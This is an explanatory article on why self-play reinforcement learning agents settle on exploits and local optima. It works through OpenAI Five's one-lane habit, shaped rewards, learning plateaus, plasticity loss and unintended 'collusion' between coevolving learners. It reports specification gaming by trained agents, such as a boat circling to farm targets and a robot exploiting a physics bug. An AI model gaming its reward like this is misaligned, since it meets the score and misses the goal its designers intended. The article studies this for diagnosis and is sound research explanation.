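# Local optima created by exploits in self-play training of game-playing agents, and why they persist

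## What self-play, exploits and local optima are

Self-play trains a game-playing program against current or past copies of itself. Researchers have used it to reach superhuman play in games including backgammon, Go, chess and poker. It can also leave a program stuck on a trick that scores well but falls far short of good play. This happened while OpenAI was training OpenAI Five, the system that defeated the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight over a map with three main paths, called lanes, and collect gold and other resources from all of them. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that at one stage the agents stayed in a single lane as a group of five and fought any opponent who approached. This brought immediate gains but hurt them later, because they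 gave up the resources of the other lanes.

A habit like this can have different causes, and each needs a different fix. The terms for distinguishing them come from both game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, using a score as feedback.

### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It chose an action about 20,000 times per game, from an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possibilities, depending on the hero. During play, the game returns a number, the training reward, and the learning algorithm changes the parameters to increase the expected total. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, writes that total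 as E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ and E is the average over all possible chance outcomes. The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to do, whether or not the training reward captures it.

OpenAI Five's reward deliberately differed from its goal, which Berner and colleagues described as maximising the probability of beating professional human players. A reward for winning comes only at the end of a game of about 45 minutes, which makes it hard to tell which of the 20,000 actions led to the win. OpenAI (2018) tested such a reward on a simpler one-against-one version of the agent, which learned about ten times more slowly and reached only the level of semi-professionals. So the team used a shaped reward, which adds points for intermediate events to those for the result. Each hero received 5 points for a win and 0.006 for every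 unit of gold it gained, lost 1 point when it died, and shared in further points when its team destroyed enemy buildings. At these raw rates, gaining about 830 units of gold gave a hero as many points as winning.

The algorithm also discounts future rewards, which favors rewards that come early. The longest half-life that OpenAI gave in 2018 was five minutes. At that setting, a win 45 minutes away counts for about a five-hundredth of its full value at the start of the game.

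Shaping can change which policy scores best. In Murphy's example, a soccer agent given a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again forever. A safe form of shaping gives each situation s a value Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains the difference when it moves to a more valuable situation and loses it when it returns, so it gains nothing by going in a loop. Over a whole game the additions cancel to a constant, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on this scheme and note that its guarantee did not apply to their version. For instance, the agent kept the points it had received for gold even after a hero spent or lost it.

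### One round of self-play

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the many varieties of self-play as versions of one loop. Each round trains a policy against opponents drawn from a store of policies, adds the result to the store, measures how the stored policies perform, and revises the rule for drawing opponents.

1. Play. Worker machines ran games in which a replica of the same network controlled each hero. In 80% of the games the latest version of the policy met itself, and in the other 20% it met an older version.
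2. Score. The system added up each hero's shaped rewards and subtracted the average reward of the enemy team. OpenAI's reason for the subtraction was to keep the agents from finding situations in which both sides profit. Without it, two teams that left each other in peace and gathered gold could both have done well.
3. Adjust. The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, compared what followed each action with what the network had predicted, and made the actions that turned out better than expected slightly more probable.
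4. Replace the opponent. After every 32 such adjustments the workers received the new parameters, so the opponent changed along with the learner. Every ten iterations the current version also went into the opponent pool, the store of past policies. Each stored version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system drew it with probability proportional to e^qᵢ. The score fell whenever the current agent beat that version, so old versions that no longer put up a fight came up less and less often.

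The pool was meant to prevent strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against other strategies because it needs only a few to beat its immediate predecessor.

The loop started from random parameters. According to OpenAI, the heroes at first walked aimlessly about the map, but within several hours they were collecting gold along the lanes, and within several days they were using basic human strategies. Self-play is attractive because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. But when one side's reward is the other's loss and the opponent is an exact copy, the average score is zero however well the two play. Engineers therefore can't tell from the training reward whether the agents are improving, and have to measure progress against outside reference opponents.

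### Where exploits come from

An exploit is a strategy that scores well by taking advantage of a flaw in the reward, the game's code or physics, or the opponents the agent trains against.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear case of a flawed reward. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face but left the blocks unstacked. Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on the description of the task, not on the learning algorithm, which worked as designed.

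The same source describes a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The reward may have been reasonable, but the designers had assumed that the simulator's physics would make walking the way to move forward, and a bug made that assumption false. An agent can exploit bugs just as it exploits loopholes in a game's rules, because it cannot tell which features of its world the programmers intended.

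The third source, which requires other players, is that a policy can come to depend on the habits of whoever it trained with. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measures this by training a pair of agents together, repeating the training several times from scratch, and then having agents from different runs play each other. In a small game of laser tag, an agent could expect to lose 34.2% of its reward when it played an identically trained agent from another run. The effect did not appear in two other games, where the agents presumably had less need to coordinate. The experiment used pairs of separate learners, not copies of a single policy, and a drop in reward doesn't prove that any agent had found a trick. But it does show that a good score against a familiar player can be partly due to that particular player.

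Calling a behaviour an "exploit" involves a judgement about what the designers wanted. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say no objective test separates the two ends.

### Optima and equilibria

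A local optimum is a policy that any small change makes worse, even though a very different policy scores better. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will stop on the first hilltop, even if there is a mountain across the valley. The hilltop's basin of attraction is the set of all places from which the walker would end up there. Engineers often minimize error instead of maximizing score, which is why Berner and colleagues use the equivalent term "local minimum" for the one-lane habit.

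In self-play, the optimization landscape changes during training because a policy's score depends on its opponent, which is also learning. Game theory has terms for describing this, and rock-paper-scissors, played for one point, can illustrate most of them.

- A zero-sum game is one in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss: the winner gets +1 and the loser −1.
- A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, it is to play paper every time.
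- A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players choose each of the three moves with probability 1/3, neither can improve on an average of zero.
- Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a policy. Someone who plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time loses 0.25 points a round, on average, to an opponent who always plays paper.

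For a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ in a two-player zero-sum game, Murphy defines exploitability as ½[max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)], where J is the first player's expected reward, the maximum is over all policies π₁′ for the first player, and the minimum is over all policies π₂′ for the second. Exploitability is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Computing it requires finding best responses, which is hard in a large game, so researchers usually train an attacker by reinforcement learning instead. An attacker that falls short of the best response underestimates exploitability, so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.

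Exploitability, despite the name, does not measure whether a policy uses exploits. The sliding robot has no opponent and therefore no exploitability at all.

An equilibrium can be suboptimal, meaning that every player could do better if they all changed strategy together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Murphy's version, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives each player −3, whereas mutual cooperation would give each −1.

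### Three cases

When self-play produces an agent with a trick that further training does not remove, there are three possible explanations.

(a) A better policy exists and the reward ranks it higher, but the small adjustments made in training never lead to it. By Berner and colleagues' account, the one-lane habit is an example, because it earned the agents less of their own reward in the long run. The remedy in principle is to change how the agent searches, by keeping its choices random for longer, starting its games from more varied positions, or beginning training from a different point. Changing the reward might also help guide the agent to the better policy, but the reward does not need correcting.

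(b) The exploit is itself the highest-scoring policy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example, a boat-racing agent that learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than any boat could score by finishing the course in the normal way. No other policy earns more training reward, so the exploit is a local optimum only with respect to the intended goal. The remedy is to fix the reward, or the code if the flaw is there. More exploration will not help and may do harm, because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a very good algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed.

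(c) The exploit scores well only against the opponents met in training. For example, in March 2017 OpenAI's first Dota agent defeated scripted bots but got confused against humans. In principle, the remedy is a wider range of opponents, including some trained specifically to find weaknesses. OpenAI instead randomised the health, speed and other properties of the units in training, after which the agent began to beat humans. Varying the game may therefore substitute for varying the opponents, though the evidence here is an informal observation, not a controlled test.

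Each case needs a different check. For (b), a human or a script can play as the designers intended. If that earns less total training reward than the exploit, the reward or the code is at fault. For (c), the agent can play opponents from outside its training to see whether its score holds. Case (a) is the hardest to establish because it requires an example of a better-scoring policy, which training has not found.

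Real agents do not always fit a single case. Berner and colleagues discovered by accident that setting 128 of OpenAI Five's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of its games against its unaltered self. A better policy existed, as in (a), but it was better only by the intended goal. Its shaped training reward was approximately the same, which they believe is why the learning algorithm never found it. Cases (a) and (c) can also overlap. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy at a Nash equilibrium does not lose on average to any opponent. If an outsider consistently beats a self-play agent, then the agent's training stopped short of equilibrium and did not reach a sounder policy that existed.

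## Why a single learner keeps a strategy that already works

OpenAI Five's one-lane habit reduced the agents' long-run reward, even though their training algorithm was built only to increase reward. It is easiest to see how such a habit can last if we hold the opponent fixed. Self-play then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, so only the learning rule, the data or the network can keep the habit in place.

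### A plateau: two actions

As an illustration, suppose an agent can play either a trick that gives a reward of r or a better action that gives a reward of r + D. The agent plays the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single adjustable number called a logit. This probability is close to 0 when θ is very negative and close to 1 when θ is very positive. The expected reward is J = r + Dp.

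Policy gradient methods, the family that includes Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), change the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1−p), so the slope of J is D p(1−p). If θ changes at that rate, then

dp/dt = (dp/dθ)(dθ/dt) = p(1−p) × D p(1−p) = D p²(1−p)².

The probability p appears squared for two reasons. The agent learns about the better action only when it plays that action, which happens a fraction p of the time. And a given change in θ hardly changes p when p is near zero.

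Integrating from a starting probability p₀ up to one half gives the time

T = (1/D) [1/p₀ − 1/(1−p₀) + 2 ln((1−p₀)/p₀)].

With D = 1, p takes about 108 time units to reach 0.5 from p₀ = 0.01 and about 1,013 from p₀ = 0.001. The unit is arbitrary because it depends on the size of the learning steps, but an action ten times rarer takes almost ten times as long to recover.

This is a plateau, a stretch of training in which the score barely improves. It is not yet a local optimum, because the gradient points towards the better action everywhere and enough training will reach it. An engineer watching the training reward for a few days could not tell it from a local optimum. An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, is meant to stop p from becoming so small.

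### A local optimum: a plan with several parts

Now suppose that the better strategy needs k changes at once. Five heroes might each decide whether to leave the lane, for example, where leaving helps only if all five go. Each makes the change independently with probability q. If nobody changes, the team gets 1; if everybody does, it gets R; anything in between pays 0. (This too is only an illustration.) The expected return is

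J(q) = (1−q)^k + R q^k,

and its slope is k[R q^(k−1) − (1−q)^(k−1)]. The slope is positive only when

q/(1−q) > R^(−1/(k−1)).

With R = 3, the threshold is q = 0.25 for two choices and about 0.43 for five. Below it, every additional update makes the plan less likely. Moving from the trick to the plan would first lower the team's return from 1 to 0.75 with two choices, or to about 0.10 with five. Raising the prize to R = 100 lowers the five-choice threshold only to about 0.24.

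If q starts at one half, any R above 1 leads to the plan. Learning settles on the trick only if something has already lowered q, which can easily happen early in training. Unskilled heroes may gain nothing by all leaving the lane, so at first R is effectively below 1 and learning correctly moves away from the plan. By the time they are good enough for R to be 3, q may be 0.05. One example of such a plan is killing Roshan, a strong neutral monster in Dota 2 that usually takes a whole team to kill.

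The valley depends on the choices being independent. If one agent made them in sequence and could see what it had already done, the valley would become a plateau. An agent that had made all but the last change by chance would always gain by making the last one. Once it did that reliably, it would also gain by making the change before it, and so on back to the first.

The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a theorem on this sequential case for softmax policies, in which the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to its logit. If every action in every situation has its own logit and the learning rate is small enough, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy.

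So in a fixed environment, a true local optimum requires something the theorem excludes, such as choices made without knowledge of one another or parameters shared across situations or actions. Game-playing networks have both. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives conditions under which a policy with shared features still converges to the best action in a one-situation task, though its reward can oscillate or plateau along the way. But *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that when such a policy learns from logged data, reweighted to correct for the policy that collected them, the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

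### How long a plateau can last

Convergence in the limit may be little comfort. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, gave the algorithm every advantage: exact gradients, a starting policy that chooses evenly among the actions, and episodes that begin evenly across all situations. They then constructed tasks, with at most three actions per situation, in which it needs at least

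(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to come reasonably close to the best policy. Here |S| is the number of situations, η the step size, γ the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ constants. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. It sits in an exponent of an exponent.

The construction is a chain of situations in which each link can be learned only after earlier links. The time to learn a link grows at least roughly as the 1.5 power of the time for the link two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one link took 1,000 updates, the link two places later would take about 32,000, and the link two places after that would take about 5.6 million.

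The bound is a worst case for the plain algorithm, and OpenAI Five used PPO. Li and colleagues contrast their result with natural policy gradient, a method underlying PPO that rescales each update by how much it changes the action probabilities. The number of updates natural policy gradient needs does not depend on the number of situations and grows only polynomially with the horizon. In the two-action example, the rescaling removes one factor of p(1−p), leaving dp/dt = D p(1−p), which shortens the times from 108 and 1,013 units to 4.6 and 6.9.

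That calculation assumes exact averages, but a real agent has to play an action before it can learn from it. At p = 0.001, it plays that action once in a thousand decisions. Rescaling doesn't help with the joint plan, because it changes the speed of the update but not its sign, so the threshold stays the same.

With three or more actions, a mediocre strategy can also gain probability faster than a better one. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and whose initial probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The logit of each action changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. The average starts at about 0.15, so the logits of both good actions rise. But the agent tries the second-best action five times as often as the best,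 so the second-best action's logit rises more than four times as fast.

Once the agent mostly plays the second-best action, occasionally trying the worst action reinforces the second-best one. Each try pulls the average reward below 0.9, which makes the second-best action's reward of 0.9 look better than average. The best action's advantage has little effect on learning because the agent almost never plays it. Policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best action.

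Mei and Osband found a similar effect in a neural network that classified handwritten digits. They trained it to answer with one particular wrong digit for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then gave it 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Over 100 runs per setting, longer training on the wrong digit led to a higher final error. With their learning rule, which gives little weight to actions that are both rare and worse than average, the final error did not depend on the length of the wrong training. But they constructed a case with a shared parameter in which their rule settles on a suboptimal policy and ordinary policy gradient does not.

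Having more actions to choose from can also lengthen a plateau. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* includes a task with only one situation, in which gradient ascent stays far below the best score for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions. OpenAI Five had thousands of possible actions, so its plateaus could be long, although most of a hero's actions at a given moment are probably irrelevant to whether its team gives up a habit.

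### Options that the agent has abandoned

An agent that learns from its own play gets little information about options it has stopped choosing. Suppose it estimates the value of each option, and each try removes a tenth of the remaining error. Halving the error then takes between six and seven tries, which is about 13 decisions if the agent chooses the option half the time and about 6,600 if it chooses it once in a thousand. Meanwhile, the agent gets better at the rest of the game, so its estimate for the rarely chosen option still reflects how well that option worked when the agent was less skilled.

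This affects PPO less in one respect, because its network predicts the value of situations rather than actions, and PPO evaluates an action by what actually followed it. But when the agent abandons an option, it also stops visiting the situations that option leads to, so its predictions for them become outdated and it never practises the skills it would need there.

Even perfectly accurate estimates would not always solve the problem. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses between two branches, S and E, where E has a base reward 0.5 higher. After either choice, the agent sees two of three input numbers and has to reproduce them, losing reward for errors. Its internal representation has only two dimensions, so the three numbers cannot each have their own.

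On branch S, numbers 1 and 2 never appear together, so the best representation for an agent that always picks S puts them on the same dimension. On branch E they appear together half the time, and the agent confuses them. With this representation, the agent's reward is 0 on S and −0.5 on E. If it switched to E and relearned its representation, its reward would be 0.5.

An agent in this position correctly estimates that E is currently worse for it, but it lacks the experience that would make E better. Shi and colleagues proved that both branches are stable end points when the agent always has the best representation for its current behaviour. It ends at E if its initial probability of choosing E is above a tipping point, which lies between about 0.38 and 0.62, and at S if it is below. S is a true local optimum, and remains one even if the agent has to choose E a small fraction of the time.

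They then tested PPO agents with neural networks on the same task. Only 4 of the 100 runs that began with a low probability of E ended up preferring it, compared with all 100 that began with a high probability. When the representation had 64 dimensions, every run ended up preferring E, regardless of its starting probability.

The general reason is that errors on a rare action add little to the overall training error. Under Shi and colleagues' bound, the estimated gap between two actions can be wrong by as much as the overall fitting error divided by the probability of the rarer action. With an overall error of 0.001, the gap could therefore be off by 0.1 if the agent takes the rarer action 1% of the time. The bound is a theorem about simplified models, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements on public benchmarks do not establish that this kind of interference caused the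 original failures.

### Discounting

Discounting makes it harder for a slow plan to displace a quick trick. In the joint-plan example with two choices, suppose the plan's reward arrives one half-life later than the trick's. The plan's reward of 3 then counts as 1.5, and the threshold rises from q = 0.25 to q = 0.40. If the reward arrives two half-lives later, it counts as only 0.75, less than the trick's reward of 1, so the trick is now the policy with the highest discounted return.

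Strong discounting can therefore turn case (a), in which learning fails to find a better-scoring policy, into case (b), in which the trick scores best. In the example, a ten-minute delay is enough to cause this change with the five-minute half-life that OpenAI described in 2018. Lengthening the horizon gives the delayed reward more weight, but it also makes learning harder. Li and colleagues' worst-case bound grows extremely fast with the horizon.

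### Interference between skills

Learning one skill can also push another back. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked this out for an agent that meets two situations and has two actions, with a different action correct in each. The agent has separate parameters for the two situations and one shared parameter, a general bias towards one action or the other. If J₁ and J₂ are its probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, then under policy gradient

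dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1−J₁)² − J₁(1−J₁)J₂(1−J₂).

The first term is the two-action formula with D = 2, and the second is the interference. At J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5, the total is about −0.006, so the agent gets worse in situation 1 even though it earns reward for acting correctly there. Its skill in situation 2 improves at a rate of about 0.10.

The interference fades only when the agent has nearly mastered situation 2, and by then J₁ is lower than at the start. The agent is near a saddle point, which is flat but has a way up, so it eventually escapes. In simulations that began with poor performance, about 20% of runs passed through a plateau where the rate of improvement was at most 0.00001. With eight situations and eight actions, typical runs learned the later skills one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

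Schaul and colleagues suggest that the situations could also be rooms, levels or opponents. An agent that learned to win brawls early might find it harder to learn to gather resources if the two skills require conflicting changes to the same parameters. Schaul and colleagues also point out that many complex tasks show no visible plateaus.

More recent evidence for order effects comes from language models. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained on chat alone. When the order was reversed, the model scored 1.3 points lower on mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. What an agent learns first can therefore limit what it learns next, but how much depends on the skills.

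### Early experience and loss of plasticity

A network's ability to learn what the data support can also decline, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A related effect is primacy bias, in which a network relies too heavily on what it learned first.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the bias on a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that stores experience and learns from it repeatedly. After collecting 100 data points, they updated the network 100,000 times on those points and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million more data points.

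Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step instead of the usual one, and it performed poorly. When they gave its stored data to a fresh network, that network improved rapidly and approached the best possible score. The failing agent had collected good enough data but could not learn from them. Primacy bias therefore differs from the problem of abandoned options, where the useful data are missing. Periodically resetting the network while keeping the data raised Soft Actor-Critic's average score, excluding the top and bottom quarters of results, from 501 to 656 across a set of control tasks.

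PPO discards its data after a few updates, so it cannot overfit to a stored batch in quite this way, but it can still lose plasticity. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports this loss across several environments in algorithms that, like PPO, learn only from current play.

The precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025). The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers had moved from blaming early overfitting to studying more measurable causes, such as units that no longer respond to any input, growing parameters and internal features that become redundant. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that as parameters grow, an update of the same size changes the network less, and that raising the learning rate again can restore much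 of the network's ability to form new features.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a link between loss of plasticity and exploration. It studies PPO agents that draw continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, from a bell curve of width σ. It proves that as σ shrinks and the agent explores less, the typical gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the objective in proportion to 1/σ². Learning steps that used to be safe then overshoot. If this is right, an agent that commits to a trick may damage its ability to learn anything else just by becoming less random.

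Their theorems do not cover agents like OpenAI Five, which choose from a list of discrete actions. In the two-action example, the average gradient shrinks towards zero instead of growing as the agent becomes less random, but this also makes it hard for the agent to change its strategy.

Long training may not be the main cause of plasticity loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained Soft Actor-Critic on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise and found that the loss was most pronounced early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates caused most of the trouble instead. An agent that keeps using an exploit for weeks has therefore not necessarily lost its plasticity.

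Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest recent comparison of a trained network with a fresh one in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, using images of handwritten digits. They first trained a network on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and compared this network with one that started from random parameters.

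Nguyen and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems a network solves at least once in a given number of attempts. Coverage fell in the pretrained network but not in the fresh one. Practice on the rare digits raised coverage at first, but it later fell as the network forgot the common digits. The more uneven the original data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits and the fewer of its parameters changed. They conclude that the network stays close to its starting point and reuses its old features. None of these experiments on plasticity involved self-play, so they show what can happen to a game-playing network but not how often it happens.

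### Do large networks avoid the problem?

One objection is that large networks rarely get stuck in bad local optima. This matches common experience in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of examples with correct answers. The usual explanation is that a network with millions of parameters, such as OpenAI Five's, can move in so many directions that at least one nearly always leads to improvement.

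But supervised learning has another advantage, which does not depend on size. When Schaul and colleagues trained their two-situation agent on the correct answers instead of on rewards, the saddle points and plateaus disappeared, even though the network was the same and the interference was just as strong. They also disappeared when the agent collected its data by acting at random, so in this comparison they depended on the policy's control over its own data. Supervised learning can still have plateaus, and Schaul and colleagues cite earlier work that found them in some simple multilayer networks.

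In the two-action example, if a teacher supplies the correct action every time, the standard supervised rule gives dp/dt = p(1−p)², with only one factor of p. Reaching p = 0.5 then takes about 5.6 time units from p = 0.01 and 7.9 from p = 0.001, compared with 108 and 1,013 for policy gradient. With a teacher, the learner sees the correct action however unlikely it was to choose that action itself, and making the network larger does not provide this.

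Size does not remove the valley in the joint-plan example either. When the five heroes learn from reward alone, the threshold depends only on R and k, as long as each hero chooses without knowing what the others will do. A teacher, by contrast, could correct each hero separately, and each correction would help.

The objection is stronger when limited capacity causes the problem. Shi and colleagues' trap disappeared when they enlarged the representation from 2 dimensions to 64. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) compares language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and reports that early training on one kind of text impaired later learning of another mainly in the smaller models. A large network therefore gives some protection against interference and primacy bias. It helps much less when the learner never tries the better action, or when a plan brings reward only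 once every part is in place.

### What changes when the opponent learns

All these results treat the payoffs as fixed. In self-play, D and R depend on the opponent and can change at any time, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

An opponent that learns to punish the trick makes the alternative relatively better. If this raises D from 1 to 10 in the two-action example, the time to reach p = 0.5 from p = 0.01 falls from about 108 units to 11. Punishing the trick helps less when the alternative is the joint plan. If the opponent cuts the trick's payoff from 1 to x, learning moves towards the plan only when q/(1−q) > (x/R)^(1/(k−1)). With five heroes and R = 3, cutting the payoff by 90% lowers the threshold for q only from 0.43 to about 0.30, and the threshold reaches zero only when the payoff does.

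The opponent might also learn something that makes the agent lose more by abandoning the trick, or it might learn the same trick and leave the payoffs mostly unchanged. A theory of one learner cannot predict which of these will happen because it doesn't model how the opponent learns.

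## Why an opponent may fail to break an exploit

An exploit should be hard to sustain when the opponent also learns. An opponent that meets the same exploit in thousands of games has many chances to find its weakness, and earns more reward if it does. Once the opponent punishes the exploit, it no longer benefits the agent, which then has to change its play. Researchers have proved a version of this argument for one class of games.

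### Convergence guarantees and their conditions

The strongest results are for two-player zero-sum games. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, explains that any policy in a Nash equilibrium of such a game is also a maximin policy, meaning that it does as well as possible against the opponent that is worst for it. An agent at equilibrium therefore does not lose on average, provided that it plays both sides of the game equally often.

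Whether learning gets there depends on the learning rule. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ, and the second player gets the opposite. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Let x and y be the first and second players' probabilities of choosing heads. If both learn by natural policy gradient, the rescaled rule that sped up the two-action example, then

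dx/dt = 2x(1−x)(2y−1) and dy/dt = −2y(1−y)(2x−1).

Under these equations, the product x(1−x)y(1−y) stays constant. It equals its maximum, 1/16, only at the equilibrium, so players who start elsewhere never reach the equilibrium. They circle it forever, each reacting to the other's recent play.

An entropy bonus fixes this. If each player also receives τ times the entropy of its policy (a measure of how random the policy is), the logarithm of the product grows at the rate

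τ[(2x−1) ln(x/(1−x)) + (2y−1) ln(y/(1−y))],

which is positive everywhere except at x = y = 1/2. The product therefore rises to 1/16 and the players spiral in to the equilibrium.

The entropy bonus is a form of regularisation, an extra term that discourages extreme policies. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, cite proofs by Liu and colleagues that policy gradient with regularisation converges in two-player zero-sum games. In time polynomial in the number of game states, the method reaches a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than a chosen amount ε by changing only its own policy.

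The guarantee requires two players, a zero-sum reward and a regularised learning rule. It also requires enough time, and a game like Go has far more positions than any computer could visit. Fan and Farina describe a further difficulty for PPO in games with hidden information, where players at equilibrium usually have to keep choosing at random. PPO judges an action partly by the randomly chosen actions that follow it, so its estimates stay noisy even when its value predictions are perfect. In mid-sized games, where they could compute exploitability exactly, a less noisy estimator reduced it by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of existing methods, so those methods had left weaknesses that better training could remove.

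Without regularisation, even perfect best responses do not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Schmid shows that if each player repeatedly switches to a best response to the other's last policy, and the policies stop changing, then they are at equilibrium. But the policies may never stop changing, even in a game where both players see everything. Suppose the first player goes left or right, and the second player then replies with a move that wins or a move that loses. If the first player has been going left, a best response for the second player is to reply correctly on the left, but it may reply badly on the right because its play there does not affect its score. The first player then switches to the right, the second player learns the correct reply there and may stop replying correctly on the left, and the cycle can repeat.

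At every step, an opponent can easily beat the second player's policy, even though the second player would always win by replying correctly on both sides. Averaging its policies over time does not help, because the average still replies badly half the time on each side. Schmid notes that in games without hidden information, this problem disappears if each best response is also optimal in the positions that the current opponent never reaches. However, self-play gives little practice in those positions.

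### The meta-game of learning

In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack tried to explain why learning through competition had worked so well in backgammon but had run into serious difficulties in many other games. They describe learning as a "meta-game of learning", with abstract roles for the ways a change to a policy can survive. The *performer* covers changes that make a policy better at the task. The *infiltrator* covers changes that spread by restricting what other candidate policies can do, for example by guiding the search towards a local optimum. These roles describe which changes survive and don't require any intent in the program.

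Suppose the positions in a game fall into two regions, X and Y, such as two styles of play. If the current policies are better at X, steering games into X is an advantage, and the habit will spread. Once most games go into X, skill at X matters more than skill at Y, so policies specialise further in X, which makes steering into X more of an advantage. The search narrows to X, even if a policy that moved freely between the two regions would be stronger.

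A second learner can break this loop. Call the learners A and B. Each is also the other's *evaluator*, because its play determines which of the other's changes succeed. When A steers games into X, B benefits from becoming good at X, and once it does, A gains less by going there. Self-play is attractive because of this correction.

But if both learners can steer the game, a longer loop can form:

1. A specialises in X, which makes it worthwhile for A to steer into X.
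2. Because A steers into X, it is worthwhile for B to specialise in X.
3. Because B has specialised in X, it is worthwhile for B to steer into X as well.
4. Because B steers into X, A benefits from specialising in X even more.

The correction and the longer loop operate at the same time, and the structure of the game determines which is stronger. When the loop is stronger, both learners reach what coevolution researchers call a mediocre stable state, in which they are well adapted to each other but play poorly by any outside standard. Blair and Pollack call such outcomes collusive, although the collusion is not deliberate. They apply the same analysis to self-play but acknowledge that the roles interact in a more complex way when A and B are a single program.

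A copy can be a weak evaluator because it shares the learner's weaknesses. Suppose two copies play equally well in one part of the game, X, and equally badly in another, Y, which their games never enter. If one copy gains an edge of s points in Y and steers games there with probability p, its average gain is s × p. When s and p are both zero, a small increase in either one alone earns nothing, because skill at Y has no effect while every game stays in X, and entering Y gives no advantage while both copies are equally bad at it. An outside opponent that knew Y could still beat them both.

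Blair and Pollack describe three forms of collusion. The first is the narrowed style of play, and the second is for the players to draw with each other repeatedly. In a zero-sum game, a draw gives each side exactly what it can expect against an equal, so the learners gain nothing by giving up draws if their first clumsy attempts to win usually lose. In the third form, the players take turns giving each other an easy win by opening with bad moves. A learner that optimized only the result of the current game would not lose on purpose, so this form probably needs a training method that judges players over several games.

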